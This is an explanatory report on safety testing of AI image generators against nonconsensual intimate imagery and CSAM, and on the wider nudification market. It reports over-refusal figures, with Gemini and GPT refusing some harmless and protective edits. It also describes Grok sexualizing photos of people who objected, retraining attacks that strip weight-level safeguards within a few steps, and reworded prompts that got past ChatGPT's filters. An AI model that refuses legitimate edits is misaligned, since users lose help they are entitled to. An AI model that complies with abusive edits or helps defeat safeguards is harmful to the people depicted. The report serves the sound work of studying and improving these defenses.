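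On a set of long, descriptive prompts, 20 and 28 percent of the pictures from the two Stable Diffusion models were unsafe, compared with 30 to 61 percent for the newer models. Stable Diffusion often responded to complicated prompts with meaningless patterns or pictures of garbled text. In a separate test with 50 such prompts, its two versions produced these damaged pictures 80 and 66 percent of the time, compared with no more than 4.5 percent for any newer model. The moderation tool classified 99.4 percent of the damaged pictures as safe.

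The damage more likely came from difficulty understanding the sentences than from a built-in resistance to unsafe requests. Leng and colleagues replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, and Stable Diffusion's damage rates hardly changed (75.5 and 66.5 percent). When they translated the long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero for unsafe content because they could not follow the prompts, while the newer models still produced unsafe pictures.

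Some older safety results are hard to interpret because a low rate of harmful pictures may mean either that a defense works or that the model is bad at following instructions. If the model is just bad at following instructions, better training will remove that protection. Testers can distinguish the two by also measuring how well the model handles harmless requests of similar complexity. The study's prompts did not ask for edits of real people's photographs, so its percentages do not estimate how often models produce nonconsensual intimate imagery.

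### Undoing changes to open-weight models

People who download a model can leave out its external filters, so researchers in the early 2020s tried to build the protection into the weights. Two of these defenses, ESD and SafeGen, trained a finished model to avoid sexual content. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that further training on unsafe pictures defeated ESD after only about two steps and SafeGen after about ten.

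Even if a filter removes every image of a subject from a model's original training data, the model can learn that subject through further training. Creţu and colleagues demonstrated this with a Pokémon character that was introduced after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried could produce the character. After further training on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 results showed it wearing glasses, a combination the training pictures were not meant to teach.

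Li and colleagues designed Patronus to survive this kind of retraining. It first changes the decoder, the part of the generator that converts compressed data into a full-size picture. The decoder learns to return a blank image when the data represent an unsafe picture, whatever the prompt. This check is part of the weights, so a user can't remove it by deleting a few lines of code.

The training program then rehearses attacks. It makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy on unsafe pictures and measures how much of the unwanted ability returns. It adjusts the protected model to keep that amount low, while continuing to train it on harmless pictures. In simplified form, the program looks for weights θ that minimize

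E[S(u, φ(M_θ))] − λE[S(b, M_θ)].

M_θ is the model with weights θ, and φ is a simulated attack on it. S measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The prompt u is unsafe, and the prompt b is harmless. E is the average over many prompts and attacks. A larger λ gives more priority to preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

After 500 steps of malicious training, the protected model's pictures still didn't show what unsafe prompts requested. They scored at most 16.5 on CLIP, a measure of how closely a picture matches a text, and the researchers consider pictures at that level to have no meaningful visual content. This is about 50 times as many steps as SafeGen withstood, but 500 steps is a small obstacle. Creţu and colleagues' retraining ran for ten times as many steps and took 16 minutes, though this comparison is rough because steps in the two studies aren't equivalent. Li and colleagues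 claim resistance only up to a given amount of retraining, and aim to make attacks more expensive.

A developer also has to apply the defense before releasing the weights, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The defense would probably do little about sexualized edits without nudity unless the developer included such pictures among the unsafe examples.

### Harmless edits that filters refuse

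Stricter safeguards block more legitimate uses. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT 200 ordinary photographs with the same instructions. Gemini refused 3.6 percent of the neutral and protective edits, and GPT refused 0.7 percent. On safe pictures whose subjects resembled prohibited material, Gemini refused 10.9 percent and GPT 7.0 percent. At the volume OpenAI reports, a 0.7 percent refusal rate would mean about 21 million refusals a week.

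Gemini and GPT also each refused about a fifth of protective edits, which were meant to make unsafe pictures safer. For unsafe sexual pictures, the overall approval rates imply that Gemini refused at least 63 percent of neutral and protective edits combined, and GPT at least 78 percent. The tools could therefore refuse to help someone blur her own body or face in an intimate picture.

Yang and colleagues don't report separate error rates for art, health information or consenting adults. A filter that looks for nudity may wrongly block all three, because a painting, a photograph showing signs of breast cancer and a couple's private picture can show as much bare skin as an abusive image. Requests to edit a real person's clothing present a similar problem. Everyone in the Reuters photographs was a reporter taking part in the test, so a tool that refused their requests was blocking edits of willing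 participants, although refusal was the right response given what the reporters had told it.

Removing subjects from the training data can also make a model worse at producing harmless pictures. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used removed about 27 percent of each collection. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its training collection included children. Filtered models also drew mothers as older. A less aggressive filter fixed some of these side effects but created others. An earlier team removed all people from its training data, and its model could no longer draw anyone.

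Safety researchers run into refusals as well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a plan to test classifiers on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, made by editing each kind into the other. Google's image editor would not create the explicit versions, so the researchers could only edit unsafe pictures into safe ones.

### Laboratory rates and real use

An experiment's failure rate doesn't show what share of real requests result in abuse. Yang and colleagues found that GPT allowed about 18 percent of edits with harmful instructions, but they wrote those instructions themselves, and most real users never ask for anything similar. The Delft study's 3 percent is instead the share of all image conversations with @Grok that contained a successful abusive request, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused such requests.

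Abusers can also try again. If each attempt had an 18 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks a request once will often block it again. But users can learn from refusals and from one another, as they did on X, so a single-attempt test may understate what determined people can achieve.

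Other experiments may overstate the danger. Leng and colleagues switched off filters that a commercial service would normally use. Yang and colleagues counted every edit for which a tool returned a picture, though some of those edits may have been harmless. The team also reached the systems through software interfaces with default settings, and a consumer app may have different checks. Companies change their filters without notice, so these rates can quickly become outdated.

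### What rival tools show about Grok

The Reuters reporters gave identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, usually with a warning about consent. This is good evidence that a company could have blocked such requests in January 2026, when Grok was still fulfilling most of them. But many of the requests were unusually easy to recognize because they stated that the person had not agreed, which real users seldom admit.

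The rivals did worse in other circumstances. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people had used both ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothing in photographs to bikinis. If xAI had used its competitors' safeguards, it would probably have prevented many of the pictures, but not all. Nobody has tested the requests X users made during the surge on another company's filters, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

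Differences in policy also affect the comparison. A service that allows nudity has to distinguish real people from invented ones, and people who have consented from people who haven't. A service that refuses all nudity avoids much of that problem, but it also refuses consenting adults. Virginia and Oregon allege in lawsuits that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If the states are right, xAI chose the harder task. That could explain some subtle mistakes, but not why Grok continued after users told it that the person in the photograph objected.

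## Testing before release: what developers check and what the checks miss

Reuters reporters showed in three days that Grok would sexualize people who had objected. A developer can run the same requests before launch and can also see which filter failed, switch filters off one at a time and retrain the model. Most large companies do some safety testing before releasing a model or feature. This usually includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system do what it should refuse to do. The companies describe their testing in system cards, also called model cards, with anything from a couple of sentences to detailed tables.

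### What the companies publish

OpenAI gives the most numbers. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) covers 3,112 images made from prompts that the company wrote to produce prohibited pictures of every kind, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgments, found that 685 of the images, or 22 percent, broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI calculated that its check on prompts would have stopped 77 percent of the 685, its check on images 87 percent, and the two together 96 percent. The remaining 27 were 0.9 percent of all 3,112 images.

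If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures, close to the actual 27. The checks therefore mostly failed on different pictures, which is a good reason to use both.

OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before generating a picture. Just 6.7 percent of its pictures broke policy, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a prohibited request into an acceptable picture. But the safeguards caught only 87.5 percent of these violations, perhaps because they were harder to recognize. About 99 percent of the final output was safe in each mode, so no one could tell from that figure alone that the safeguards did worse in thinking mode.

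In September, OpenAI broke down the results for Images 2.5 by type of harm. Among prompts for sexual pictures, 0.52 percent got a prohibited picture past the safeguards in one version of the model and 1.04 percent in the other, compared with 2.07 percent for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI reported no separate result for nonconsensual intimate imagery or for sexual images of minors. The table puts "compromising depictions of real people" in a catch-all category with religious satire and several other things, so it can't show how often the product would sexualize a photograph of someone's colleague.

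The cards are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 let through 0.9 percent of all test pictures in its standard mode in April, but 1.64 percent when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6, released in November, and another for a classifier that detects CSAM.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the published test that most closely resembles the abuse itself. An outside firm, Cinder, tested the five open-weight FLUX.2 models specifically for NCII and CSAM, using about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and some with uploaded pictures. The prompts included requests to undress a clothed person, make someone look younger and combine several people in one scene. Human labelers checked, among other things, whether the person in the resulting image was undressed and still identifiable. Cinder tested early,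 intermediate and final versions of the models, so Black Forest Labs could retrain them between rounds.

Black Forest Labs gives only relative results. The five models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as other popular open-weight models, and 77 to 98 percent fewer than their own earlier versions. Without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether a 98 percent reduction means a fall from 50 percent of requests to 1 percent or from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

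Microsoft publishes less. Its *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), from March, describes several rounds in which a red team attacked the model across eight categories of harm and developers fixed the problems. The number of findings "decreased significantly", and the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. That model accepted only text. MAI-Image-2.6, released in August, also edits photographs, but the *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) contains only two sentences about safety tests. Microsoft tested "a range of adversarial safety scenarios" and found performance "broadly consistent with the prior model version". The card doesn't mention any test on photographs of people.

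*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card, lists automated tests, human red-teaming, evaluations by staff outside the development team and a review before release. Google DeepMind says its content-safety tests cover child safety. The card gives no safety results for the image model, although it has two tables of quality scores, including one for edits to characters. Google had people compare the model's edits with those of competitors, including Grok Imagine, and also assessed edits over several turns, so it clearly has the means to test long editing sessions.

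xAI does not appear to have published a card for Grok Imagine at all. In July 2025, the month it launched that model, it also released its chatbot model Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. It has published cards for later chatbot models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) deals with malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities such as hacking and weapons development. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section on child safety, but Grok 4.6 produces only text.

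The table compares what the other four companies report about their safety tests.

| Developer and model | Test set | Uploaded photographs | Several turns | Outside testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 (standard mode) | 3,112 images, all kinds of harm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.9% prohibited and not blocked |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Fixed set, apparently 193 sexual prompts | Some requests based on images, source not given | Not reported | Not reported | 0.5% and 1.0% of sexual prompts |
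| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 | About 3,800 prompts, NCII and CSAM only | Yes, source not given | Not reported | Cinder | Over 10 times fewer failures than rivals, no rates |
| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | Not described | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | "Broadly consistent" with previous version |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Not described | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None |

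A company may test more than it publishes, but outsiders, including the people whose photographs end up in these tools, can't rely on tests they know nothing about.

### What a good score can prove

A service can pass every test and still produce many abusive images. Suppose a tester sends 500 prohibited requests and the service blocks them all. If the true leak rate, the share of prohibited requests that get through, is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.6 percent, but at that rate a million prohibited requests would still produce about 6,000 images.

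After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The tester would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to bring that limit down to one in 10,000.

Even if a safeguard rarely fails, repeated attempts raise the chance that a user gets a prohibited picture. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Companies could measure and report how many testers got a prohibited picture within, say, 20 tries.

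By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's results for sexual prompts are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. If the better version of Images 2.5 failed once in 193 tests, its true failure rate on such prompts could be from about 0.01 to 2.9 percent. The improvement from four failures to one may be due to chance, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often prohibited pictures reached users was statistically significant.

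OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many of the requests are for prohibited sexual pictures. As an illustration rather than an estimate, if one in 10,000 were, that would be 400,000 requests a week. A leak rate of 0.52 percent would let through about 2,000 pictures, and 2.9 percent more than 11,000. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts for its tests, so ordinary abusers may succeed less often than its testers did, or more often if they learn from one another.

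This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. A developer may learn little more from 500 prompts that reword the same 20 ideas than from 20 prompts, and 20 tests could all pass even with a leak rate of about 14 percent.

A fixed set of prompts is also a weak test because abusers change their wording when a company blocks it. The security firm Mindgard found a prompt that led ChatGPT to make gory and sexualized pictures. Its researchers then made small changes to the prompt and again got disturbing pictures, according to a BBC report carried in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Developers need new attacks for each round of testing, preferably from people who didn't build the safeguards.

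A grader can also be consistently wrong. OpenAI uses ten judgments to reduce random mistakes, but all ten are based on the same policy. If that policy doesn't treat the removal of a hijab as a violation, the picture will be judged safe all ten times.

None of these companies' cards gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse. A service could get a perfect safety score by refusing to edit any photographs, so without this figure a reader can't tell a precise filter from one that blocks nearly everything with a person in it.

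### Testing for abuse as scholars define it

Most published tests check whether a picture breaks a company's content policy. If image-based sexual abuse is defined by missing consent, as McGlynn and Rackley argued, a test also has to include the circumstances of the request. Testers could submit the same photograph and edit three times: with no information about the person, with a statement that she agreed, and with a statement that she objected. The Reuters reporters ran the third version, and Grok usually failed. The second version is harder to score because the statement may be a lie, so the developer has to decide beforehand what evidence of consent, if any, the product will accept.

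The test should also include edits that humiliate without nudity, such as a sexualized pose, added injuries or the removal of religious clothing. Black Forest Labs came closest to a consent-based test, since its labelers considered whether a real person was still identifiable. But the two factors it names for NCII are identifiability and undress, so an image of a fully clothed woman in a degrading scene might not count. OpenAI includes compromising pictures of real people but gives no separate result for them. Microsoft and Google have published nothing that shows how they handle such edits.

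Testers need photographs of private people, because a filter that recognizes only celebrities could otherwise score well without protecting anyone else. The people in the photographs have to agree to the specific edits, to who may see the results and to when the company will delete them. Ding and colleagues point out that deepfake researchers have themselves used nude images without consent. A safety test that used such pictures would repeat the wrong it is supposed to prevent. Reporters at Reuters and CBS News ran tests with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, so a company with thousands of employees should be able to do the same, provided that nobody feels pressure to volunteer. Black Forest Labs used uploaded pictures but doesn't say whose they were. The other developers don't report using photographs of private people.

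Many abusive conversations on X combined several small edits, so testers should run whole conversations and compare the final picture with the original photograph. No developer in the table reports doing this for safety. Testing this way would take more work than sending single prompts, because each conversation can branch after every reply, but testers could automate much of it and have people check the final pictures.

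Where a picture appears also matters. A tester who used only the standalone Grok app would have missed that @Grok posted its edits under the victim's own photograph. xAI's privacy assessment left this out too. In January, outside testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grok in the mobile app, on the website and through the public account on X, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". A test before launch could do the same with closed accounts and measure how quickly the person in the photograph can get the result removed.

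OpenAI treated publication as a separate risk for Sora 2, its video generator, which has a social feed, and applies stricter thresholds to videos that appear in the feed. Microsoft says it evaluated the safeguards in its products, which is better than testing the model alone, but it doesn't describe any test of public sharing. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that Canada's privacy law doesn't expressly require privacy assessments. But she reads the Grok findings as a sign that regulators will expect companies to check for foreseeable misuse, and to check again when a product gains new functions.

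Survivors of this abuse should help write the tests. They may know which kinds of picture an abuser would send to an employer, or what happens after a victim reports a post, and engineers are unlikely to guess all of it. Ding and colleagues used material from advocates and support organizations as well as academic studies when they mapped the technology behind the abuse. Survivors can suggest scenarios and comment on the definition of a failure without looking at abusive pictures, and companies should pay them for this work.

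No developer reports that survivors took part in its image tests. Microsoft brought in unnamed "subject matter experts" in March, and Black Forest Labs worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, to remove known CSAM from its training data. Both are useful, but neither is the same as asking survivors what to test for.

By these standards, Black Forest Labs' test is the strongest published one, though it only partly meets the criteria on consent and photographs. OpenAI has better statistics, but on less relevant prompts. The Microsoft and Google cards contain too little to score, and xAI has published nothing to score for the product that caused the crisis.

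### The legal risk of testing for CSAM

A company can test its safeguards against adult NCII with willing adults, but it can't do the same for CSAM, because no child can consent and a successful attack would create an illegal image.

In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess CSAM. The definition covers computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act. The law has no exemption for companies testing their own products. People who possess fewer than three images have a defense if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but that is of little use to a red team that needs hundreds of attempts. Prosecutors might never charge a company that was honestly trying to make its model safer, but its employees would depend on the prosecutors' judgment.

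This makes developers cautious about what they test and what they say about it. Runway, an American company that makes video and image generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models before release "to the extent legally permissible". Developers can stay within the law by checking whether a filter refuses a written request, without letting the model generate an image. They can also test separately whether a model generates images of nude adults and whether it generates images of children. Neither approach shows directly what the model would produce if the filters failed. Creţu and colleagues' test with glasses had the same limitation.

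Cinder tested the FLUX.2 models with requests aimed at producing CSAM, and human labelers classified the results by apparent age, nudity and other sexual features. Black Forest Labs, which is based in Germany, doesn't explain the legal arrangements for this work.

The law also makes it hard to check the classifiers that developers rely on. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that companies can buy fewer than five classifiers that detect new CSAM, and that most of the platforms that disclose which outside product they use name one from either Thorn or Google. Because possessing the test data is illegal, it is hard for suppliers to evaluate their classifiers rigorously, and with so few competitors they have little incentive to publish an evaluation. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using Thorn's classifier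 on material that users upload. A weakness in one of these classifiers could therefore affect many services, and an outside researcher would have few lawful ways to find it.

The UK government proposed a way around the problem in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check a model's safeguards by trying to produce CSAM with it. They would test under conditions meant to keep the material secure and protect the staff who see it. The amendment would also cover tests for NCII and extreme pornography.

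The main difference is that an authorized tester in Britain knows beforehand that the work is legal, and on what conditions, while an American company has to rely on its lawyers' reading of statutes that don't mention testing. But the British scheme, as proposed, allows companies to test and doesn't require them to. It also changes only British law, so an American developer would have to keep the pictures, and probably much of the work, out of the United States.

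None of this explains the gaps in testing for adult NCII. Testers could have discovered, without creating CSAM, that @Grok would edit a photo of a clothed adult to show them in a bikini.

### Can a test foresee a viral trend?

Companies can reasonably object that they could not have predicted from laboratory tests what happened on X in late December. A red team of 20 people can find out that a tool will undress someone in a photo, but not that hundreds of thousands of people will suddenly want it to, or that they will copy one another's requests in public.

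That is true of the timing and scale, though not of the abuse itself. People had been publicly using @Grok to undress women in photos since the spring, and a test in the summer that repeated their requests would have found the problem. A developer that knows a safeguard fails can tell that a trend exploiting it would be dangerous, even without predicting one.

A developer can also prepare for problems it can't predict by releasing a feature to a small group first and widening access only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI began Sora 2 with limited invitations and set stricter moderation thresholds for content involving minors. It said it would adjust the system as it learned how people used it.

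Small trials can still mislead, because invited users know the company is watching and may have little in common with the people who later misuse the product. A trial is also of little use unless the company has decided which results would stop the launch. Grok's months of public image editing before December could have served as a trial, but xAI then made the tool more powerful and easier to find.

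Developers can also set an alarm that goes off when use changes suddenly. By the New York Times reporters' count, @Grok posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before December 31, then averaged about 490,000 a day. An alarm set at three times the earlier level, or roughly 104,000 images a day, would have gone off.

A surge in volume can come from a harmless trend, so the company would need to look at what people were making. It could classify a random sample of 1,000 images every day, which would measure the share of sexualized pictures to within about three percentage points. If that share rose from 10 to 50 percent, staff would see it the same day. AI Forensics did a similar analysis of 20,000 images from outside X, and X and xAI had much better access to the data.

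xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, near the start of the surge, touches on this problem. xAI observes there that social media platforms rely heavily on users' reports to discover new forms of abuse, and that such reports are less useful when people use AI out of public view. @Grok's pictures were public, so users could report them. But a company that waits for reports learns about a picture only after somebody has seen it, and often the first person to complain is the victim.

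An alarm helps only if someone can act on it, so the company needs to decide in advance who may switch a feature off, including over Christmas, and what level of abuse requires it. It doesn't have to shut down the whole product. xAI blocked sexualized edits through @Grok on January 8 and extended the block to Grok's other versions six days later, so it could evidently control them separately. It could have turned off image editing in public replies at the end of December while it worked on better filters.

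Each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualized images of women, based on the average posting rate during the surge and the newspaper's cautious estimate that 41 percent of the posts were such images. Switching the feature off on the first day of the surge would have prevented most of these images, though it would have come too late for thousands of women.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported in June that xAI was exploring whether to expand its audits, privacy assessments and evaluations before release, and asked xAI for a progress report within three months. If xAI publishes the evaluations, they would be its first public test results for the image generator.

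Developers can't monitor or recall downloaded copies of open-weight models, so volume alarms and off switches don't work for them. This makes testing before release even more important, but Black Forest Labs says its evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive further training.

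## Nudification services and open models: studies of the wider supply

People who want a sexual image of someone else can get one without a mainstream image generator. They can upload a photograph to a nudification service, run an open-weight model on their own computer or ask a stranger on a forum to make the picture. Researchers have studied these sources mainly through what sellers and users show publicly, so they know more about what is available than about how many abusive images people make.

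### Websites that sell undressing

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites in July 2024. They found the sites through nonprofits' lists and through articles ranking the "top" apps, which a new user might also read. They considered it unethical to upload anyone's photograph, so they recorded what the sites advertised, which may differ from what the sites deliver.

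Nineteen of the 20 sites specialized in undressing women in photographs. Eighteen offered to do this automatically, nine could also show the person in a sexual act, and five could put the person in different clothes, such as a bikini or lingerie. Ten sites stated that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, three of them only in their terms of service. Some sites asked users to confirm that they had consent, but the researchers describe none that checked. Four let people start making images without an account.

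The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research charity, found 181 nudification sites in March 2026. According to ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the sites together had about 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million. ISD could reach 163 of the sites from the UK, and only two of those verified that users were adults.

These figures measure interest in the tools rather than how often people use them for abuse. Someone who visits three sites may count as three visitors, and ISD included face-swapping, video and clothes-changing tools that also have harmless uses. The market's growth is also hard to measure. Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 services in September 2023, but ISD counted more than five times as many sites, so part of the increase may come from a wider search.

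Most sites give away a few images, then sell subscriptions or credits at roughly 10 to 50 cents an image. Many pay commissions of up to 50 percent to people who bring in customers, according to an article published by the computing research association USENIX. Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied let their highest-paying customers connect other software to the service. Those customers can then open their own nudification sites without building a model, so several websites may depend on the same service.

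### Downloadable models of real people

Users can train an open-weight model to generate a new face with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of further training that needs little computing power. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input by W, a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. LoRA keeps those million numbers fixed and trains two smaller tables, B with 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and A with 10 rows and 1,000 columns. The layer then uses W + BA in place of W. Training adjusts only 20,000 numbers, 2 percent as many as in W, and produces a small file that other people can add to their own copies of the model.

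Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for models of real people on two large model-sharing sites. On one of them, users had labeled 34,439 models as depicting celebrities by the end of 2024, and people had downloaded these almost 15 million times in about two years. Some uploaders needed only 20 photographs of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Of the 2,083 models of real people that the researchers examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

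The researchers did not run the models, so they don't know how many people used them for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude". But the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. Its rules applied mainly to the displayed sample pictures, so the site allowed models that could produce explicit images if their samples were not explicit.

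The same site apparently enforced its ban on realistic depictions of minors much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce such images, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM. This suggests the site could have done more about models of adults.

Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its first Flux model. By December, 44 percent of the site's LoRA files for Flux depicted real people.

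Users of model-sharing sites can also offer rewards for models or images they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 321 such requests for deepfakes on one site, 289 of women and 31 of men. Only 24 were openly sexual, so most are not evidence of sexual abuse.

### Forums and commissions

MrDeepFakes, the website that many members of r/deepfakes moved to after Reddit's ban, was both a video site and a market where members could pay others to make custom deepfakes. The site allowed only celebrities as targets. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, cites a study by Han and colleagues that counted 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts there.

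4chan's board for adult requests has no such restriction, and most of the images there are free. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected the board's posts from January 27 to March 8, 2026. Their software identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos, or nearly 600 a day, and classed 56 percent as showing non-celebrities. Earlier research had put that share at 4.7 percent.

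This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier studies covered places such as MrDeepFakes that excluded or discouraged private targets. The software also treated every AI-generated sexual image as an image of a real person, so it may have counted invented women as private individuals. The requests are better evidence: Cui and colleagues found 16,876 of them, three-quarters for people who weren't celebrities, and requesters usually supplied a photograph. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 earlier opening posts from the same board and found that 86 percent asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

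Most requesters got nothing, as far as Cui and colleagues could tell. They matched only 23 percent of requests to a result, though they probably missed some because their software had to recognize the person's face. Sixty-one people with consistent usernames posted a fifth of all the material, and one of them posted 780 items. Some used the free pictures to advertise paid work elsewhere. Some accepted only private individuals as targets or asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which ties the abusive image to her real identity.

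These producers rely heavily on open-weight models. By the software's estimate, the Stable Diffusion family made 42 percent of the fully generated images, and a single open-weight video model made two-thirds of the videos. The video model's developer says it removed inappropriate material from the training data, but users can restore the model's ability to generate such material through further training.

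Sellers also offer commissions on ordinary commercial sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on a large freelance marketplace. About 83 percent advertised features that could produce deepfakes, and 88 percent broke the marketplace's rules. More than half targeted OnlyFans, where people sell adult content, so some buyers may have wanted pictures of themselves or of invented characters.

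### Why rules for large developers miss much of this supply

Ding and Suresh call the independent face-swapping models and the nudifying programs built on them a "malicious technical ecosystem". They argue that the defenses NIST describes are poorly suited to it, for three reasons. Watermarks and labels identify a picture as fake, but many of these tools already label their pictures, which still hurt the people shown. Databases of known illegal images help developers remove CSAM from training data, but a comparable database of nonconsensual images of adults is hard to build because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. Prompt filters and red-teaming with hostile prompts depend on the user typing a request, but on many nudification sites the user only uploads a photograph.

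All three rest on the assumption that the developer is trustworthy and the user is the problem. The owner of a nudification site has no reason to install a filter that blocks the site's product. Rules requiring developers to test and filter their models will therefore do little unless someone can also shut down those who ignore them.

The 4chan findings complicate this argument, because established companies released Stable Diffusion and Flux. Rules about what developers must do before publishing a model's weights could cover future models like these, but not the copies people already have. It is unclear how much such rules would affect nudification websites, since no study known to Ding and colleagues has traced which models those sites use.

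Their map of the wider system, published in 2026, covers eleven kinds of technology. Training data, models and the apps or websites that run the models make it possible to create the images, and other channels distribute them. Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools. Developer platforms and service providers, such as web hosts, keep the tools running, and payment processors let the tools' owners earn money. Many of these businesses are large companies with reputations to protect, so they are easier to pressure than an anonymous site owner.

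### The companies that sustain it

ISD traced the sources of the 161 million visits that the ten most popular sites in its sample received from December 2025 to February 2026. About half the visits were direct, which usually means the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. A quarter came from search engines, 16 percent from links on other websites, 3.6 percent from social media and 2.7 percent from display advertising. Direct visitors must have learned the address somewhere, so these shares probably understate how much search engines and advertising matter. The social media share amounts to 5.8 million visits, of which 1.8 million came from YouTube and 1.3 million from X.

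ISD also found that more than 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools ran on Facebook and Instagram in the UK between April and July 2025. Meta, which owns both platforms, had promised in June to act against such promotion.

App stores also earned money from these tools. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, that found 55 apps that could undress women in images in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Some of the apps had other uses, so the download count doesn't show how many people wanted to make nude images.

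Other large companies provide basic services to nudification websites. An Indicator audit of 85 of these sites, which Ding and colleagues also cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

The payment arrangements are harder to trace. ISD's software detected established card processors on dozens of the 181 sites, but when its researchers examined 28 sites closely, they found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Customers see a familiar checkout page, but the card company may not learn what they bought. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. One site recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream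 payment companies knew about these uses.

### What happened when companies withdrew

MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after seven years. Its owners said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service and that they had lost too much data to continue.

The closure removed a place to share and commission images, but not the tools for making them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted it as progress against distribution but judged nudification services to be as entrenched as ever. Activity rose on three other forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, but Congress had passed a law against such images a week before the closure, and the study can't separate the effects of the two events.

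Around the same time, the main model-sharing site in the Hawkins study banned all content based on the likeness of real people. 404 Media found that users moved more than 5,000 of the models to another site. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier, but other copies survive elsewhere. Nearly all the sexual models that 4chan users linked to in early 2026 were on an archive that preserves files removed from other sites. Of the models that Cui and colleagues traced there, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once. The main model-sharing site lost mainstream payment processing in May 2025 and turned to cryptocurrency.

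More recently, Apple and Google removed dozens of apps from their app stores after the Tech Transparency Project's report, yet ISD easily found others in March 2026. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. ISD doesn't report whether people who would have used the apps went to websites instead.

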